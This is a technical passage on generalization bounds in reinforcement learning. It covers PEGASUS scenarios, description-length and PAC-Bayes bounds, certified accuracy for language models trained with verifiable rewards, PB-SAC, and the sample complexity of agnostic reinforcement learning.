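Learned targets cause no difficulty if the bound is on the final policy's expected reward instead of a value function's accuracy. The rewards come from the environment or from a program that checks answers, so the bounded quantity contains no earlier estimate. Training may still use a learned value function, but the bound does not depend on it. Steier points out that such bounds require neither realizability nor Bellman completeness.

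The learner chooses the policy after seeing its data, so the policy still depends on the data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* that the data also change with the policy, whereas in supervised learning the examples come from the same distribution whichever predictor the learner picks. Each policy produces its own distribution of episodes, so episodes from one policy do not directly give the average return of another.

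### Fixing the random numbers in advance

*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) removes this second difficulty by separating the randomness from the policy. It assumes a simulator that computes the next state as $s' = g(s,a,p)$, where $p$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that the user supplies. For example, if an action leads to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3, $g$ can return the first state when $p \le 1/3$ and the second otherwise. Most computer simulators already work this way, because they draw their randomness from a random number generator.

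A scenario $\omega$ consists of a starting state and one random number for each step. Given a scenario, the return $G(\pi,\omega)$ of a policy $\pi$ is a deterministic function. The learner draws $m$ scenarios once and scores every policy on all of them:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m G(\pi,\omega_i).$$

For a policy fixed in advance, this is an average of independent terms, so the union bound for finite classes applies to a finite class of policies $\Pi$, with $\log|\Pi|$ in place of $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ and the width $B$ of the range of returns in place of $H$.

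Ng and Jordan test the method on a maze of 5 by 5 squares in which the agent loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal. The agent has eight possible observations and four actions, so there are $4^8 = 65{,}536$ policies, few enough to try them all. With their discount factor of 0.99 and horizon of 100, returns lie between $-63$ and 0. Estimating the expected return of one fixed policy to within 5 with 95% confidence takes about 300 scenarios, and doing so for all 65,536 policies at once takes about 1,200. In their experiment, surprisingly few scenarios were enough to find good policies.

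For infinite classes, the size of the policy class alone may not determine the error. With two actions, the VC dimension of the policy class is enough to bound the error, and the required number of scenarios does not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the transitions. With infinitely many actions, uniform convergence can fail even for the class of policies that always take the same action. Ng and Jordan construct a process in which every action leads to a reward of 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. In their simulator, each action $a_i$ has its own set $U_i$ of random numbers that lead to $-1$. Each $U_i$ has total length 1/2, and every union of finitely many intervals with rational endpoints and total length 1/2 appears as some $U_i$. For any finite list of scenarios, some $U_i$ contains none of the random numbers drawn, so the estimated value of $a_i$ is 1 although its true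 value is 0.

A simulator that returned $-1$ for $p \le 1/2$, whatever the action, would describe the same process without this problem. Ng and Jordan's theorem for infinite action sets therefore measures the size of the class of transition functions that the policies and the simulator produce together. It assumes that no function in this class magnifies a small difference between inputs by more than a factor $B'$. Over $H$ steps a rounding error can grow by $(B')^H$, but a finer cover offsets this and adds only a term proportional to $H\log B'$ to the logarithm of the cover's size, so the number of scenarios stays polynomial in the horizon.

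The second experiment trained a policy with 30 weights on 30 scenarios to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. Ten trained policies, each tested on 50 rides, reached the goal after at most about 1.07 km, while an earlier method took about 7 km. The union bound does not explain this success. With 30 scenarios, the bound for a single fixed policy is already a quarter of the range of returns, and the uniform bound becomes vacuous if each weight can take seven values.

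### A prior in place of a count

The union bound above divides the failure probability $\delta$ equally among the policies, but unequal shares work just as well. Before seeing the data, the learner assigns each policy $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$, with a total of at most 1. If $h$ may fail with probability $\delta P(h)$, the failure probabilities still add up to at most $\delta$. Solving Hoeffding's inequality for the error gives, for every $h$ at once,

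$$V(h) \ge \hat V(h) - B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h)) + \log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With a uniform prior over a finite class, $\log(1/P(h))$ is the logarithm of the class size. A prior that gives some policies more probability can lower the term for them while raising it only slightly for the others. The class can be infinite if the learner can list its members.

A code that writes each policy as a string of bits supplies such a prior, provided no policy's string is the beginning of another's. If $C(h)$ is the length of the string for $h$, then the sum of $2^{-C(h)}$ over all policies is at most 1. Setting $P(h) = 2^{-C(h)}$ gives $\log(1/P(h)) = C(h)\log 2$, so a policy with a short string has a tight bound, however large the class from which the learner picked it. The learner must fix the code before seeing the data; otherwise it could assign the shortest string to whichever policy did best.

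If the weights are real numbers, a single network usually has prior probability zero. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by applying to a policy drawn at random from a distribution $\rho$, which the learner may choose after seeing the data. They replace $\log(1/P(h))$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(\rho\,\|\,P)$, which is the average under $\rho$ of the log ratio of the probabilities under $\rho$ and $P$. The two are equal when $\rho$ puts all its mass on one policy $h$ from a list. When $\rho$ is the prior restricted to a set $\mathcal{B}$, the divergence is $\log(1/P(\mathcal{B}))$, and the same prior mass $P(\mathcal{B})$ appears in the analysis of Thompson sampling.

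### Language models trained with verifiable rewards

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply a description-length bound to language models trained with verifiable rewards. The model writes a response to a prompt and a program checks it, for instance by comparing its final answer on a mathematics problem with the known solution. The reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, so the expected reward is the model's accuracy on new prompts from the same source.

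A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. Zhu and colleagues move this randomness outside the model, as Ng and Jordan did for simulators. At every step, they draw independent noise $\xi_v$ from the standard Gumbel distribution for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The model picks the token with the largest value of $\ell_v/\tau + \xi_v$, where $\ell_v$ is its score for $v$ and $\tau$ is the sampling temperature. The token probabilities are unchanged, but the whole response is now a deterministic function of the prompt, the noise and the model. Wang and colleagues had already used the same method for the transitions of a decision process.

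Let $\hat R(h)$ be the average reward of model $h$ on $m$ training prompts with $n$ responses each, and let $C(h)$ be the number of bits needed to describe how $h$ differs from the base model. The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected reward $R(h)$ of every $h$ satisfies

$$R(h) \ge \hat R(h) - \Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\log 2 + 2\log C(h) + \log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

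The term $2\log C(h)$ accounts for marking where the description ends. The proof applies the prior-weighted union bound twice, once to the choice of prompts and once to the noise, which adds the factor $1 + 1/\sqrt n$, or 1.125 with 64 responses per prompt. The second application is unnecessary if the evaluation noise is drawn after training, because a pointwise bound then covers the noise.

Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when the square root is below 1. For $m = 10{,}000$ prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, this requires a description shorter than about 28,800 bits, or 1,800 weights of 16 bits each. The square root is about 0.06 when $C = 100$ bits, but about 23.5 for a million such weights, which is as uninformative as the covers that count a network's weights.

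#### Training a model with a short description

The bound does not depend on how training found $h$, so training can use many more parameters than the final model. Zhu and colleagues start from Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights, and train a teacher with LoRA. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a low-rank correction to each weight matrix.

They then train a much smaller correction, the student. The student generates its own responses, and the training signal at each token is how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. This signal is more informative than a single reward at the end, and on mathematics it gave 10% higher training rewards than direct reinforcement learning of the same small correction. The student has only 16 trainable numbers in each of 249 parts of the network, or 3,984 in total. Fixed matrices, computed from the base model and a random seed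 chosen in advance, turn these numbers into changes to the weights.

Finally, they round every number to one of five values. At 16 bits each, the 3,984 numbers would take about 64,000 bits, and the penalty for the mathematics model would be 25 percentage points. Rounding and an efficient code reduce the description to 7,726 bits and the penalty to 8.6 points. The 7,726 bits include 80 for the five values and 4 to identify which of ten rounding schemes gave the best bound.

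The table shows the four tasks. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues estimate accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 of the prompts, which adds another 2.2 points to the penalty. The last column gives the total from their formula at 95% confidence.

| Task | Training prompts | Description length | Accuracy minus bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
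| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The bounds are 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. They are the first non-vacuous bounds for models of this size trained with verifiable rewards. The students keep 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Without distillation, the bounds were 15% lower on average. Replacing the small correction with an ordinary LoRA correction to the same model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding.

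In the database task, the model can query the database for up to five turns before it answers. The theorem still applies because the database responds deterministically, so the whole exchange is still a function of the prompt, the noise and the model. If the environment were random, its randomness would also have to come from noise whose distribution does not depend on the model.

#### What the certificate adds to a test set

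The certificate applies only to the student and gives no guarantee for the more accurate teacher. It also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. The base model's four billion weights add nothing to $C(h)$ only because they are fixed independently of the training prompts. The mathematics questions come from a public collection released in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in 2026, so its training data could have included them. If it did, the proof does not strictly apply.

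A test set would give a tighter bound. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for prompts not used in training, which doesn't include the description length. With 4,096 such prompts and 64 responses to each, the penalty is 2.4 points for any model, including the teacher. There were enough prompts for such a test, since 200 training steps with 64 prompts per step use at most 12,800 of the 456,285 mathematics prompts. The compression bound is more useful when no data can be held out, or for explaining why training generalised. In the mathematics task, what the student learned fits into less than a kilobyte, which is too little to store the answers to hundreds of thousands of questions.

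Zhu and colleagues use the version for fresh data to test each student on the other three tasks. All twelve bounds are non-vacuous, and nine exceed the base model's accuracy. Training on mathematics helped on every other task, while training on database queries made the model worse at mathematics.

### A PAC-Bayes bound as a training objective

When the environment is itself random and the data are whole trajectories, the successive steps of a trajectory depend on one another. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, a paper first released in October 2025, derive a PAC-Bayes bound for this case. Suppose the data contain $T$ trajectories of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. For every distribution $\rho$ over policies, the average true value exceeds the average estimated value minus

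$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^{2H}}{T(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau_{\min}\Big(\text{KL}(\rho\,\|\,P)+\log\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

Here $\tau_{\min}$ reflects the mixing time, the number of steps after which the current state is almost independent of the initial state. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds relied on the Bellman error, so the required sample size grew as $1/(1-\gamma)^4$. The new bound applies directly to returns, and its required sample size grows as $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a fixed mixing time.

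The gain depends on fast mixing. If the trajectories are independent, a simpler proof can ignore what happens within each trajectory and treat its return as a single number between 0 and about $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and long trajectories, the new bound is smaller than the one from this simpler proof only when $\tau_{\min}$ is below about 200.

Zitouni and colleagues build the bound into Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control that trains a policy and a value function together. Their version, PB-SAC, keeps a Gaussian distribution over the policy's weights, centred on the current policy. Every 20,000 steps, it collects new trajectories and adjusts the distribution to improve the bound. Between these updates, it explores by drawing several policies from the distribution and following the one whose action has the highest estimated value. Each update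 can make the value function inaccurate for the new policy, and performance at first dropped after every update. PB-SAC prevents this drop by holding the policy fixed while the value function adapts.

The divergence from the prior can easily make the bound vacuous. In the experiments, the Gaussian starts with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. If the prior and posterior both have this standard deviation and their centres are a distance of 1 apart, the divergence is 5,000. For 100 trajectories, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau_{\min} = 10$, the penalty is then about $159R_{\max}$, although no return can exceed $100R_{\max}$. PB-SAC therefore occasionally moves the prior towards the current policy. The later bounds remain valid because PB-SAC computes them on trajectories collected after the move.

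In million-step tests on four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d), PB-SAC achieved returns competitive with those of Soft Actor-Critic. Its certified lower bounds rose as the policies improved and became informative within 100,000 steps on HalfCheetah. On a version of Ant with very delayed rewards, PB-SAC outperformed Soft Actor-Critic and eventually overtook PBAC, an earlier method designed for such problems.

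These certificates are less rigorous than the theorem because the true mixing time is unknown. PB-SAC estimates it from how long rewards and state features stay correlated. An estimate that is too high only loosens the bound, but one that is too low makes it tighter than the theorem justifies, so Zitouni and colleagues use the largest estimate so far. PB-SAC computes its reported certificate on trajectories that it did not use to update the distribution, so, as with the language models, a simpler bound without the divergence term would also be valid.

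### Finding a good policy in the first place

A certificate applies to the policy that training found and does not measure how hard it is to find a better one. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two actions each, and only one of the $2^{20}$ possible action sequences earns a reward of 1. About 880 scenarios are enough to estimate the value of every sequence to within 0.1, but computing the estimates requires running all million or so sequences in the simulator. An exploring agent again faces the problem of finding one good action among $A$, now with $A = 2^{20}$. Until the agent finds the rewarded sequence, a certificate for its policy is correct but does not rule out a return of zero.

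Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studies how many samples this search takes when the learner knows only a class of policies and has no value functions or models to choose from. The number depends on the spanning capacity of the class, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step in any deterministic process. In the example it is $2^{20}$. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) describes it as the size of the largest haystack in which the class allows a needle to be hidden. Li shows that the spanning capacity determines the worst-case number of samples when the learner has a simulator. Without one, even a small spanning capacity does not guarantee that few samples are enough.

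Li also proves that a learner of this kind can need a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even when a single data distribution would cover every policy in the class. Methods that learn value functions can use such coverage. Bounding returns directly avoids the problem of learned targets, but a learner that uses only policies and their returns may be unable to explore efficiently.

Language models avoid much of this search because the base model already solves some of the problems. Zhu and colleagues sample eight responses to each prompt during training. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of the groups of eight contain a correct response, and the rest provide no evidence about which responses to favour.
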